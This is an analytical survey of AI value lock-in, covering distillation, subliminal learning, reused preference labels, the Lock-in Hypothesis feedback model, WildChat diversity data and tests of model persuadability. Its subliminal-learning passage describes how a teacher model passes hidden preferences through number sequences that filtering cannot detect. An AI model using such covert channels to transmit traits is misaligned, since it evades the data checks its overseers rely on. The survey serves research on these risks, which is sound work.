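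Models' vocabulary can change faster than their ideas, though. Schaeffer and colleagues tested mostly newer models than the original *Artificial Hivemind* paper did, and four in five answers still compared time to a river. The two studies used different sets of models and worded the prompt differently, so this isn't a measured trend. But tracking only vocabulary over time could show a complete change of style while users kept getting the same metaphor.

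## How values could pass from models to people and into later models

An old model could pass its values on to a new one by any of four routes.

| Route | How it works | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI text in training data | People publish text that the old model wrote, and the developer collects it with the rest of the web | Two copies of a model, trained with and without the AI-written text, express different values |
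| Training on outputs | A developer trains a new model on the answers of an older or rival one | Models trained on the answers of teachers with opposite values differ in the same direction as their teachers |
| Reused preference data | Developers keep training on old comparisons of answers | Copies of one model, trained on different comparisons, express different values |
| Changed users | The old model changes what people think, and their writing and ratings train the new one | People assigned at random to different models come to differ, and so do the models trained on their data |

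An old model and a new one may share a value because the rules stayed the same or the raters were similar, so a match between them is weak evidence for any of these routes. To test one route, a researcher has to change it, hold the rest fixed and see whether the new model's values change.

For AI text in training data, that experiment requires two large training runs and a reliable way to identify the AI-written text, which is hard when detectors can fail on text from a new model version. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites work by Shumailov and colleagues showing a related effect called model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose information about the original data. Unusual opinions might be among the things lost, but this is a guess, since the result is about data in general rather than values.

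### What a student picks up from its teacher

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Developers use it to make smaller or cheaper models, and some use a competitor's model as the teacher, according to *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025). *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) mentions OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek used ChatGPT this way. If companies do this often, their models could converge without anybody intending it.

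A student model can learn its teacher's values from answers that have nothing to do with values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained students on a teacher's answers to 5,000 task questions sampled from each of several datasets. None of the questions asked for an opinion, but the students' preferences between demographic groups still moved towards their teacher's for every dataset, student model and kind of teacher training in the study.

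An even odder version, subliminal learning, works through strings of numbers. Cloud and colleagues reported it in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría repeated and extended the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, actor or politician, then had it continue number sequences. After filtering the output, they trained a student model on 10,000 sequences and asked it for its favourite. A control student was trained on sequences from the same teacher without the instruction.

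With Qwen2.5-7B, the student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the control student. Filtering for suspicious content would hardly help, because the signal isn't visible in the number sequences. A classifier trained to distinguish the sequences of a teacher that favored pandas from the control's scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.50.

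The effect varies a great deal, though. It was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B, and it was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. A few preferences shifted in the opposite direction from the teacher's. For example, Qwen students of teachers that preferred dogs named dogs less often than the control did. Naming a favourite politician is also very different from holding that politician's views. And in all these tests the student started as a copy of the model that played the teacher, which resembles a developer reusing its own model more than a company copying a rival's.

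Students don't inherit everything from their teachers. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) covers eight methods for making models rely less on misleading patterns in their data. Students often didn't inherit the improvement, and many relied on those patterns more than their teachers did. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped responses to 10.5 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9 percent for the ordinary version. That comparison alone doesn't show that the stereotypes came from the teacher, since any further training might have weakened the student's earlier safeguards.

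*Imprinting* (2026) has a good design for separating these explanations. The researchers prepared three versions of a teacher model, one inclined to accept harm, one inclined to avoid it and one unaltered. All three answered the same science and technical questions, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Students trained on each teacher's answers therefore see correct answers to the same questions, so a consistent difference in the students' attitude to harm would have to come from how the teachers wrote.

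### Old preference labels

Preference data, the comparisons that developers use in post-training, can outlast the model or the raters that produced it. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of a training set of about 796,000 examples pooled from eight public sources. GPT-4, a model from 2023, supplied the preferences for at least 45 percent of the examples, so researchers who train a new model on this set are still using GPT-4's judgments.

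Those judgments often differ from human ones. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports only 59 to 68 percent agreement between humans and GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback, the largest of the eight sources. Some of the disagreement is noise, but any consistent preference in GPT-4's scores would pass into every model trained on the data.

Datasets of human comparisons also favor some traits over others. The three examined in *Feedback Forensics* (2025) all favor longer answers. Two clearly favor polite answers, while the third, from a public site where users vote between chatbots, hardly does. To measure a dataset's effect, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) trains two starting models on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods, producing eight models. If the four models trained on one dataset share a tendency that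 the other four lack, the dataset is the likely cause.

All this evidence comes from open models and public data. Commercial developers may reuse preference data just as heavily, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

### Counting the same evidence again and again

The route through changed users is the hardest to test, and it is the subject of *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. In the formal model there, Qiu and colleagues have a group of people and one AI model try to estimate an unknown number. It works in rounds:

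1. Each person takes a noisy measurement of the number and averages it with their earlier ones. This private estimate gets steadily more accurate.
2. The person combines the private estimate with the AI's latest stated belief, giving more weight to whichever is more confident.
3. The AI combines everybody's stated beliefs in the same way and announces the result.
4. Everyone measures again, hears the new announcement, and repeats the process.

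Each person mistakenly treats the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already incorporates that person's earlier belief. The AI makes the same mistake with people's beliefs, which already incorporate its last announcement. As a result, both count the same measurements as new evidence each time around the loop.

Let *p* be the confidence that comes from someone's own measurements and *q* the total confidence of the belief they state (both are precisions, meaning 1 divided by the variance). For person *i* and the AI, labelled *M*, each round gives

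$$q_i \leftarrow p_i+\lambda_2\,q_M \qquad\qquad q_M \leftarrow p_M+\lambda_1\sum_i q_i$$

Here λ₁ is how far the AI trusts each person, which stands for how strongly it learns from people's preferences, and λ₂ is how far each person trusts the AI. A value of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means accepting its stated confidence in full. *N* is the number of participants including the AI, so there are *N* − 1 people. One unit of the AI's confidence reaches each person as λ₂ units and comes back as λ₁λ₂ units from each of them. A round trip therefore multiplies it by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂, and the threshold is

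$$(N-1)\times\lambda_1\times\lambda_2=1$$

With 100 people and one AI, *N* is 101. The table assumes that both sides trust each other equally.

| Trust (λ₁ = λ₂) | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Effect of each round trip | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 × 0.0025 = 0.25 | Old evidence shrinks to a quarter | The group approaches the true number |
| 0.1 | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | Old evidence returns at full strength | The group approaches the true number but is overconfident |
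| 0.2 | 100 × 0.04 = 4 | Old evidence quadruples | The group settles on a false number |

In the bottom row, five round trips multiply the weight of the earliest evidence by 1,024, while new measurements add weight only at a steady rate, so later evidence soon hardly counts. The private estimates still approach the right answer, but nobody gives them much weight.

"False" here can mean very slightly wrong. The theorem is that a group above the threshold has zero probability of settling on exactly the true number. With 100 people making independent errors and trust of 0.2, the final error would typically be less than a tenth of one person's measurement error, because the early rounds already average over so many people. More seriously, if the early evidence had misled everyone in the same direction, the group couldn't gradually correct itself as an ordinary group would.

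### What the threshold assumes

The result holds only if nobody corrects for the double counting. If the AI could subtract its own influence from what people tell it, the loop would stop amplifying.

The lock-in result also assumes that trust stays the same as the group grows. Under that assumption, trust of just over 0.001 on each side would pass the threshold with a million users, which makes lock-in seem almost unavoidable. However, Qiu and colleagues note in a footnote that people tend to trust each voice less in a larger group. If a developer gives each user a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the AI learns from the average user and doesn't grow more confident with each additional one. The product then equals λ₂, so lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

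Some of the model's assumptions matter less. Lock-in can still occur if trust differs between people and changes slowly, as long as the sum of all the products λ₁λ₂ stays clearly above 1. Other assumptions leave out things that would work against lock-in, such as people checking facts or an AI learning from sources other than its users. The model also leaves out conversation between people.

For values, the largest assumption is that there's a true number to measure. No measurement settles, for example, whether voting should be compulsory. But a group might still become very sure of its early leanings and stop responding to new arguments.

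### One hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with opinions expressed in words. They used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate both 100 people and the authority those people consulted. The topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. One was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority stated a belief based on the group's opinions, and the simulated people updated theirs. GPT-4.1 placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

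On all four topics, the group's opinions ended close to 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two camps, with a mean near 0.5, and after 200 rounds had clustered tightly around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that the pattern held across eight runs.

The prompts made a moderate outcome unlikely because they told each simulated person not to call the issue complex and to take "a unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words, which left no way to express indecision. All the participants were also copies of one model, so they may have drifted towards that model's own opinion of Ginsburg. A control group consulting an authority that never saw the group's opinions would help show whether the loop or the model's own opinion caused the convergence.

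### Diversity in real conversations

The third part of the study uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free site. It covers 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year, from 2023 into 2024. Another language model extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change", and a clustering program arranged them in a tree with related concepts on the same branch. The main analysis keeps only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

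Qiu and colleagues call their main measure lineage diversity. Take two concepts at random from users' messages and find the smallest branch that contains both. If |*T*| is the size of the whole tree and |*T<sub>uv</sub>*| the size of that branch, the measure is

$$D=\frac{\log|T|-\log\,\mathrm{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log|T|}$$

where E is the average over random pairs. It is 1 if the concepts are all unrelated and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares a branch of 1,000, then *D* is 0.5.

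The measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose 99 percent of pairs in that tree are completely unrelated and 1 percent pair a concept with itself. The average inside the logarithm is then about 10,000, and *D* drops to 0.33. A burst of near-identical requests could therefore lower the score even if the other requests stayed just as varied.

Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell significantly in GPT-4 conversations and rose significantly in GPT-3.5 conversations. Qiu and colleagues then tested whether the slope of the trend decreased on the dates when the site switched to a new version. On the main measure, it decreased at all three switches they could test.

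| Switch to | Main measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | Significant downward bend | Significant on all five |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 version | Significant downward bend | Significant on one of five; one points upwards (p = 0.06) |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | Significant downward bend | Broadly the same result |

The paper's results table gives the direction and significance of these bends but not their size. Sizes can be calculated from a further check on the most active 1 percent of users, and they show that the effect, if real, is small. The check compares each user with themselves and controls for time, language, conversation length and other factors. On the main measure, each version update was associated with a fall of about 0.11 standard deviations (the published coefficient divided by the spread that remained within and between users), with a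 p-value of 0.07. Two other measures, how evenly a user's concepts spread over topics and how little two conversations overlap, fell by about as much, and those falls were significant. The remaining three measures showed no clear effect.

Among less active users, diversity rose with the number of conversations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that newcomers gradually discover more uses for the chatbot, and that people who find it less useful drop out.

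The hypothesis may also not be fully independent of the data used to test it. According to the abstract of an earlier workshop version, "observations of diversity loss" in ChatGPT usage data prompted the study. If those observations came from WildChat, the later analysis partly re-examines the pattern that suggested the hypothesis.

### Whether the users changed or were replaced

A population can lose diversity without any of its members changing. If a site's early users talk about many topics and a wave of newcomers all want help with the same kind of story, the site's conversations become less varied overall.

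In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024 and also sampled conversations from the whole user population. Across the population, simple look-ups fell from 62 to 49 percent of conversations, and requests to generate text rose from 6 to 12 percent. Individual users changed much less. Most of the trend came from newcomers who used the chatbot differently from the start.

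The mix of tasks shifted even more in WildChat. Hicke and Tomlinson classified its conversations and found that text generation grew from 23 to 55 percent of them. They also found that WildChat over-represents expert users and contains many automated requests. Qiu and colleagues had removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated, and their evidence for falling diversity was stronger when they left those conversations in. Automated requests that the filter missed could therefore account for some of the remaining fall.

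The check on heavy users compares people with themselves, so newcomers can't explain its result, but a change in what those people used the chatbot for still could. Someone who moves from asking about elections to writing fantasy stories will mention different concepts even if their politics haven't changed.

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), another study of WildChat users, reports contrary evidence. It looked at 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their first requests to the new model differed more from their last requests to the old one than those last requests differed from one another. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to experimenting. The study concerns how people phrase requests, not what they believe, and these users chose to switch models, whereas users don't choose a version update.

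The same study found that individuals settle into two to four ways of phrasing a request within about five conversations, but don't become more like one another. A measure that follows each user separately would record this as a loss of diversity, even though the group as a whole stayed as varied as before.

The analysis also tests only part of the loop. A bend on the day of a switch would suggest that the new model affected what people wrote. The full loop also requires that the new model learned from people its predecessor had influenced. Qiu and colleagues assume that each version was trained on newer human data, and only OpenAI could confirm what that data contained.

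### Changed opinions and changed words

The evidence that models can influence people is stronger than the evidence for a complete loop. In one of several experiments cited by Qiu and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had people write about social media with an AI writing assistant set up to favour one side. In a survey straight afterwards, the participants' own opinions leaned towards that side.

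The best evidence they cite for a longer-lasting effect is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against their particular reasons. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The study tested deliberate persuasion about a matter of fact, so it doesn't show how using a chatbot for recipes and emails affects someone's values. Most people would also welcome this kind of persuasion, because the model gave reasons.

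Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied vocabulary in academic talks posted on YouTube. Speakers used words common in ChatGPT's output, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some of them may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, in which case the words had not entered their own vocabulary. Recordings of unscripted conversation would be better evidence.

In ordinary chatbot use, people show less sign of changing how they speak to the machine. In Zhu and colleagues' data, people who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. After adjustment for differences between users, use of "please" hardly changed from one conversation to the next.

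Even a brief effect on people is enough to carry a model's values into the next model's training data, although lock-in among people requires lasting effects. Suppose that a rater spends the morning with a chatbot that favours compulsory voting, and in the afternoon prefers answers that favour it too. Those preferences stay in the training data even if the rater returns to their old opinion by the weekend.

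### Data for following the whole loop

An outside observer would need to link four sets of records that nobody outside a developer can currently put together:

- Opinions over time. The same people should answer the same value questions before they start using a model, while they use it, and some months after they stop.
- Exposure. For each person, the observer needs to know which model version they used, on what dates and for what tasks. Developers could assign versions at random. Outsiders could come close with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers, as Qiu and colleagues suggest.
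- Training data. The developer would have to disclose which conversations, ratings and web pages went into the next model, when people wrote them, and how much of the text came from AI. For reused preference data, the observer needs to know who or what supplied the labels.
- The next model's values, measured with the same instrument as the old model's.

It is getting harder to find a comparison group of people whom AI has not influenced. *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out that proposed remedies assume an "AI-free human baseline" that may no longer exist. Even people who have never used a chatbot read articles and hear arguments that others wrote with one. Opinion surveys from before 2022 can partly substitute for such a group, though opinions have also changed since then for other reasons.

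Even with all these records, the developer could not rule out that the new model resembled its predecessor because the rules had stayed the same. To test whether the value had passed through people, the developer could train the final stage of the new model twice, once on ratings from heavy users of the old model and once on ratings from similar people randomly assigned to use a model that leaned differently. If the two versions then differed on compulsory voting in the same direction as the models their raters had used, the value would have passed from a model to people and into the next model.

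## Telling lock-in from justified stability

Suppose the last five releases in a model line have all condemned slavery, and have all favoured rent control in 70 percent of their answers. Both results are equally stable, but informed people disagree about rent control, and the 70 percent may have lasted only because nobody at the company changed the training data that produced it. Five more releases with the same scores wouldn't show whether either value had lasted for good reasons.

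To tell lock-in from justified stability, a researcher has to try to change the value or find out what happens when others try. Five tests do this, but any of them can mislead, so a finding of lock-in should rest on several.

### Do good arguments move the model more than bad ones?

The researcher writes strong and weak arguments for both sides of a question, all of similar length and tone, and has people rate them. The model answers the question, reads one argument and answers again. As a control, it also reads an irrelevant text of the same length. The invented figures below show how many percentage points three models moved from their original answers, after subtracting the shift seen with the control text.

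| Model | After a strong argument | After a weak argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| Dogmatic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pliable | 27 | 25 | 2 |

The quality of the argument makes hardly any difference to either the dogmatic or the pliable model, although they would look like opposites if the researcher counted only how often each gives way. The dogmatic pattern points to lock-in, particularly if the same model readily accepts strong arguments for the side it already favours. The test can't identify lock-in on slavery, because nobody can write a strong argument for slavery, so a model with good values would also score near zero.

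The strong and weak arguments should be far apart in quality. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had two Gemma 4 models compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. When the ratings were close, the models chose the higher-rated argument only 55 and 57 percent of the time. When the ratings were far apart, they chose it 93 and 95 percent of the time. (These figures leave out pairs on which a model had no stable preference.)

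A harder version uses real arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum Change My View, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply changed their view. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the published error rates.

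| Model | Accepted replies that had worked | Accepted replies that had failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% | 9 |

GLM-4.7 seems too hard to persuade and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite too easy, but they are about equally bad at separating the two kinds of reply. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models, with a difference of 18 points between the two kinds.

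The models are judged against what persuaded one person on Reddit, who may have fallen for a bad argument or ignored a good one. The models were also defending somebody else's opinion. Still, it is hard to attribute some of the differences to better judgment by the models. Replies that brought in new material persuaded people more often, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post.

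Human ratings of argument strength have a similar weakness. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate arguments about policies such as oil drilling and tax cuts. The models' ratings matched people's moderately in one study and hardly at all in another. But in the original experiments, people told that an issue was polarised rated arguments partly by party, so a model that matched them perfectly would have copied their partisanship.

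The test can also mislead if a version of a text meant to be more persuasive also adds new facts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), additions such as self-criticism by the narrator changed 10 to 12 percent of models' verdicts about who was to blame in a conflict. A narrator who admits to always behaving badly has supplied evidence as well as rhetoric, so a changed verdict may be reasonable.

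Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of persuasion in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. One model tried for ten rounds to change another's position on moral dilemmas and safety questions. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 73 percent of cases when the persuader relied on information, 66 percent when it appealed to empathy, and 64 percent when it cited elites. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 27, 29 and 15 percent. Claude changed its position much less often, and it also seems to have given less weight to the opinions of elites. However, the arguments weren't matched for quality, and some questions were about whether to help with a harmful request, where giving way is a failure.

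### Firmness as integrity or dogmatism

Parikh found that newer models give in to pressure less often, but hardly any of the objections in his scenes were good ones. A model would score well on firmness both for refusing to agree that 5 × 9 is 54, which shows integrity, and for refusing to reconsider its view on rent control after reading a sound objection, which would be dogmatism.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) notes that a judge who never changes their mind is a bad judge, and so is one who always sides with the most convincing advocate. The experiment uses 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges disagreed. Stronger and weaker models write the arguments for each side, and another model decides the case. If replacing a weak advocate with a strong one reverses the decision,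 the outcome depended on the advocacy, since the facts and the law stayed the same. But the strong advocate may have found a better legal point, so the paper also examines legal content and rhetorical form separately.

How much a model changes its answer in response to an argument also depends on how far the argued position is from its own. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them an argument for another point on the scale. On average, the models closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap when that point was one or two steps away, but only 7 to 24 percent when it was four or more steps away. The effect of distance hardly changed after controlling for how persuasive, clear and well targeted the arguments were, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, judged their persuasiveness.

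Resisting positions far from one's own can be rational, because someone who thinks a position is almost certainly wrong needs a better argument to adopt it than someone who already finds it plausible. The prompts also reminded each model of its earlier answer, which may have encouraged it to keep that answer. To separate dogmatism from well-founded confidence, a researcher could steadily strengthen the argument while keeping the distance between the model's position and the one being argued for fixed. A dogmatic model would keep its position even as the argument improved.

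A model can become more consistent in its verdicts while also becoming easier to influence. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small Gemma 4 model to produce arguments that it judged to be better. After training, reversing the order of the options changed 6.6 percent of its verdicts on difficult dilemmas, down from 14.3 percent. Its advice also became more direct. But it accepted a user's framing of a problem more often (7.5 percent of posts, up from 5.2) and chose the correct moral of a fable less often (53.4 percent, down from 56.5). A persistence study that only reshuffled the options would have found more settled values, but would not have detected the model's greater tendency to accept a user's framing.

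### Do its answers follow changes in evidence, law or public opinion?

A researcher first looks for an event that happened after the old model's training data ended and before the new model's did, such as the publication of a large study finding that rent control reduces construction. Before testing the new model, the researcher asks the old one whether such a finding would change its view of rent control, and by how much. The researcher then asks the new model three kinds of question: whether it knows about the study, whether it supports rent control, and, as a control, whether it supports some unrelated policy.

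A new model would show signs of lock-in if it described the study correctly and agreed that the study counts against rent control, but still supported the policy exactly as before. If the model doesn't recognize the study, the researcher should put the study in the prompt and ask again.

Before testing a model for lock-in, researchers have to decide which of its answers should change when laws or public opinion change. A new law should change what the model says is legal, but not necessarily what it says is right. A shift in public opinion should change its account of what people think. If its moral answers also followed public opinion, it would stop condemning slavery in any society that approved of it. A model whose moral answers stay the same when public opinion shifts may therefore be behaving well.

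The closest evidence comes from reasoning puzzles. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models new facts that supported or contradicted a conclusion they had already reached. In 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, the models showed a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion. Sometimes a model correctly labelled the effect of the new fact but then gave a conclusion that didn't fit the label. This is the same pattern as accepting the rent-control study and then ignoring it, but nobody knows whether the models do this as often with political questions.

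The *Martingale Score* measures such a bias without anyone having to know the right answer. Its inventors, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, start from the principle that a rational person can't predict which way they will change their mind. If they could, they should have changed it already. A judge model rates the strength of a model's belief from 0 to 1 before and after it reasons about a question, and the researcher fits a line through the results for many questions:

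$$b_{\text{after}}-b_{\text{before}}=\beta_0+M\,b_{\text{before}}+\varepsilon$$

The score *M* is positive when a model's beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. Suppose a model's belief goes from 0.2 to 0.1 on one question, stays at 0.5 on another and goes from 0.8 to 0.9 on a third. *M* is then 0.33, whereas a rational reasoner would score about 0. A study by He and colleagues found positive scores across several model families, including on posts from Change My View. On forecasting questions whose answers later became known, higher scores were associated with lower accuracy.

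A model can score low without being open to revising its beliefs. If its beliefs never change, it scores exactly 0, because every change is 0. Random error in the first measurement also lowers the score, since a belief that measured high by chance will tend to measure lower the next time. The score is therefore useful only if the model has been shown to change its beliefs and there are enough repeated answers to keep the noise down.

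A model that changes its views with every new text is no more reassuring than one that never changes them. Geng and colleagues had models read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answer 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed 27 percent of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18 percent and GPT-5 changed 14 percent. According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by Geng, the models became more conservative after reading conservative texts and more progressive after reading progressive ones. Reading only one side's texts gives little evidence about which side is right.

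The summary describes Grok 4 as "trained on" these texts, but the model only had them in its context, the text it can see during a conversation. Unlike a change in training, which affects every user, a change in context lasts only as long as the model has that context. A user could persuade a model to drop its support for rent control every evening and find the same support the next morning, both in that release and in the next one.

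### Can changed training or instructions move the value, and at what cost?

A researcher can measure how hard a value is to change by fine-tuning copies of an open-weight model on increasing numbers of answers that take the opposite side, and recording how many it takes to move the value by, say, 20 points. Any loss of general ability or change in other values also counts toward the difficulty. Repeating the procedure on a few comparison values shows whether the difficulty is unusual. A value that is far harder to change than the others, or that returns after ordinary further training, is a candidate for lock-in. But this resistance can also be deliberate and welcome, as when a developer makes a model's refusal to help build weapons hard to remove.

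Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that the values of small models can change quickly and with little compute. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters at many points during post-training, using 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. On immigration, the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers rose by 38 points when it trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Nearly all of the rise came in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, neutrality barely changed and support rose by 15 points. These shifts matched the data, as 72 percent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral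 and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's makers set out to teach a view on immigration.

The next stage, training on people's or models' preferences between answers, usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to common preference datasets, where the better and worse answers differ mainly in style and take the same side. But in their own figures for climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca had on immigration.

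To test the explanation, they generated 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training the Llama model on these pairs with a method called DPO raised its support for immigration by 53 points when the data favoured support, but moved it only part of the way towards opposition when the data favoured that side. Another method, PPO, had almost no effect, probably because it penalises the model for moving far from where it started. The model moved further when the penalty was smaller.

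The fine-tuned models did no worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but Bhatia and colleagues don't report whether changing a model's view on immigration also affected, for example, its honesty. Nobody outside the companies can check whether values are as easy to change in large commercial models. If they are, a leaning that lasts for five generations does so because the company keeps using similar data. The company's habits and incentives would then be the obstacle to change, and tests on the network alone wouldn't find it.

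Changing the instructions is easier still. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.6 Max in May 2026. The system prompt gave each model either no political personality or one of 12, which ranged from moderate to hardline versions of four positions. The models answered 70 political questions ten times. The personality accounted for 88 percent of the variation in economic scores and 93 percent of the variation in scores for progress versus tradition. Differences between models accounted for less than 3 percent.

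Those percentages depend on the study's design. Telling models to be revolutionaries and hardliners will produce a wide range of answers, and a narrower set of personalities would have made the models' own differences look larger. The models also had to choose a fixed answer and could not express reservations. Playing a hardliner on request is weak evidence that a model's usual view is open to revision.

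The limits of the steering may be more informative. On a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100), the models averaged about 56 without a personality. The most authoritarian prompt lowered that to about 6, while the most libertarian one raised it by only 29 points. Bućan and colleagues attribute differences like this largely to where models start. But the models moved 89 percent of the way to one end and 67 percent of the way to the other, so the starting point doesn't explain all of the difference. The models also seldom ended up economically left and traditional, or economically right and progressive, even when prompts asked for those combinations. Many voters hold such combinations of views, and they may have trouble getting a model to argue from their point of view. The audit didn't measure what else steering changed besides the political answers.

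### Would independent models reach the same view?

If models built from different texts, with different raters, all favour the same policy, that is some evidence that the reasons for it are good. How much depends on whether they are really independent. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and that each of ten models has a 70 percent chance of finding it. For one model, the right answer is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3 times, as likely as the wrong one. If ten independent models agree, the odds that their answer is right go up by

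$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{10}\approx 4{,}800$$

If ten models independently reach the same opinion, and each one multiplies the odds that the opinion is correct by 2.3, a person who began with even odds should end up 99.98 percent sure. If all ten models copied one source, they count as only one opinion, and the person should be 70 percent sure.

A small suspicion of copying removes nearly all of the evidence. The table assumes that either all ten models copied the same source or none did, but most real cases lie in between.

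| Chance that all ten copied one source | Agreement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,800 |
| 0.1% | 95 |
| 1% | 12 |
| 10% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 2.3 |

The drop is so steep because ten independent models would all choose the wrong answer only about six times in a million. So when all ten are wrong, the reason is almost always copying, even if copying is rare.

The calculation also assumes that each model does better than a coin toss. If a prejudice in the training text gives each model only a 40 percent chance of being right, agreement among ten independent models is evidence against their answer, by 58 to 1. Models trained separately on the books of several slaveholding societies could all agree that slavery is acceptable because the books share that prejudice.

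The best procedure would be to train several copies of one network on texts from different places and periods, with raters from different populations. Agreement that disappears when the sources differ suggests that common data or copying was sustaining the value. An easier procedure is to estimate dependence between models from the mistakes they share. If two models each get 30 percent of factual questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9 percent of the questions. If they always fail together, both will be wrong on 30 percent. But two models may share a source for their facts and not for their values, or the reverse.

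The limited evidence gives little support to the idea that models reach their positions independently. In *Value Drifts*, one network took different positions on immigration after training on different examples, so at least in small models the position depends on the data. Chen and colleagues found that eight models agreed with one another about persuasive replies considerably more than any of them agreed with people. Bućan and colleagues found that the most authoritarian prompt shifted seven models' answers on much the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models. This similarity could come from common training text, training on one another's output, or simply a shared understanding of what authoritarians believe.

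Models can also disagree without either being mistaken. On questions where reasonable people differ, models built from different traditions should give different answers.

### Who outside the developer can obtain a revision?

A value may be very easy to change, yet nearly everyone it affects may be unable to get it changed. Researchers therefore need to know who can get it changed, and on what grounds.

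| Who | What they can change | How somebody else could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Answers in their own conversations | No need, since others aren't affected |
| A business that builds on a model | The instructions for all its customers | Complain, or go elsewhere |
| The developer | The written rules and the training | Complain, publish criticism, or go elsewhere |
| A government as a customer | The conditions for models it buys | Vote, lobby or go to court |
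| A legislature | The rules for every developer it can reach | Vote, lobby or go to court |

Bućan and colleagues point out that the system prompts that shifted their models so much are mostly controlled by businesses and developers. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of businesses that use its models, then those of users. Publishing such a document lets critics quote a rule they object to and check whether it changes. But OpenAI can rewrite the Model Spec whenever it likes, and Anthropic can do the same with its constitution. Someone with a good objection has no right to a revision or even a reply.

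Governments have more leverage. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models shouldn't favour. The order covers only what agencies buy, so a company could sell the government one version and everyone else another. But the company might find it simpler to change the model for all its users, including people abroad who can't vote in American elections.

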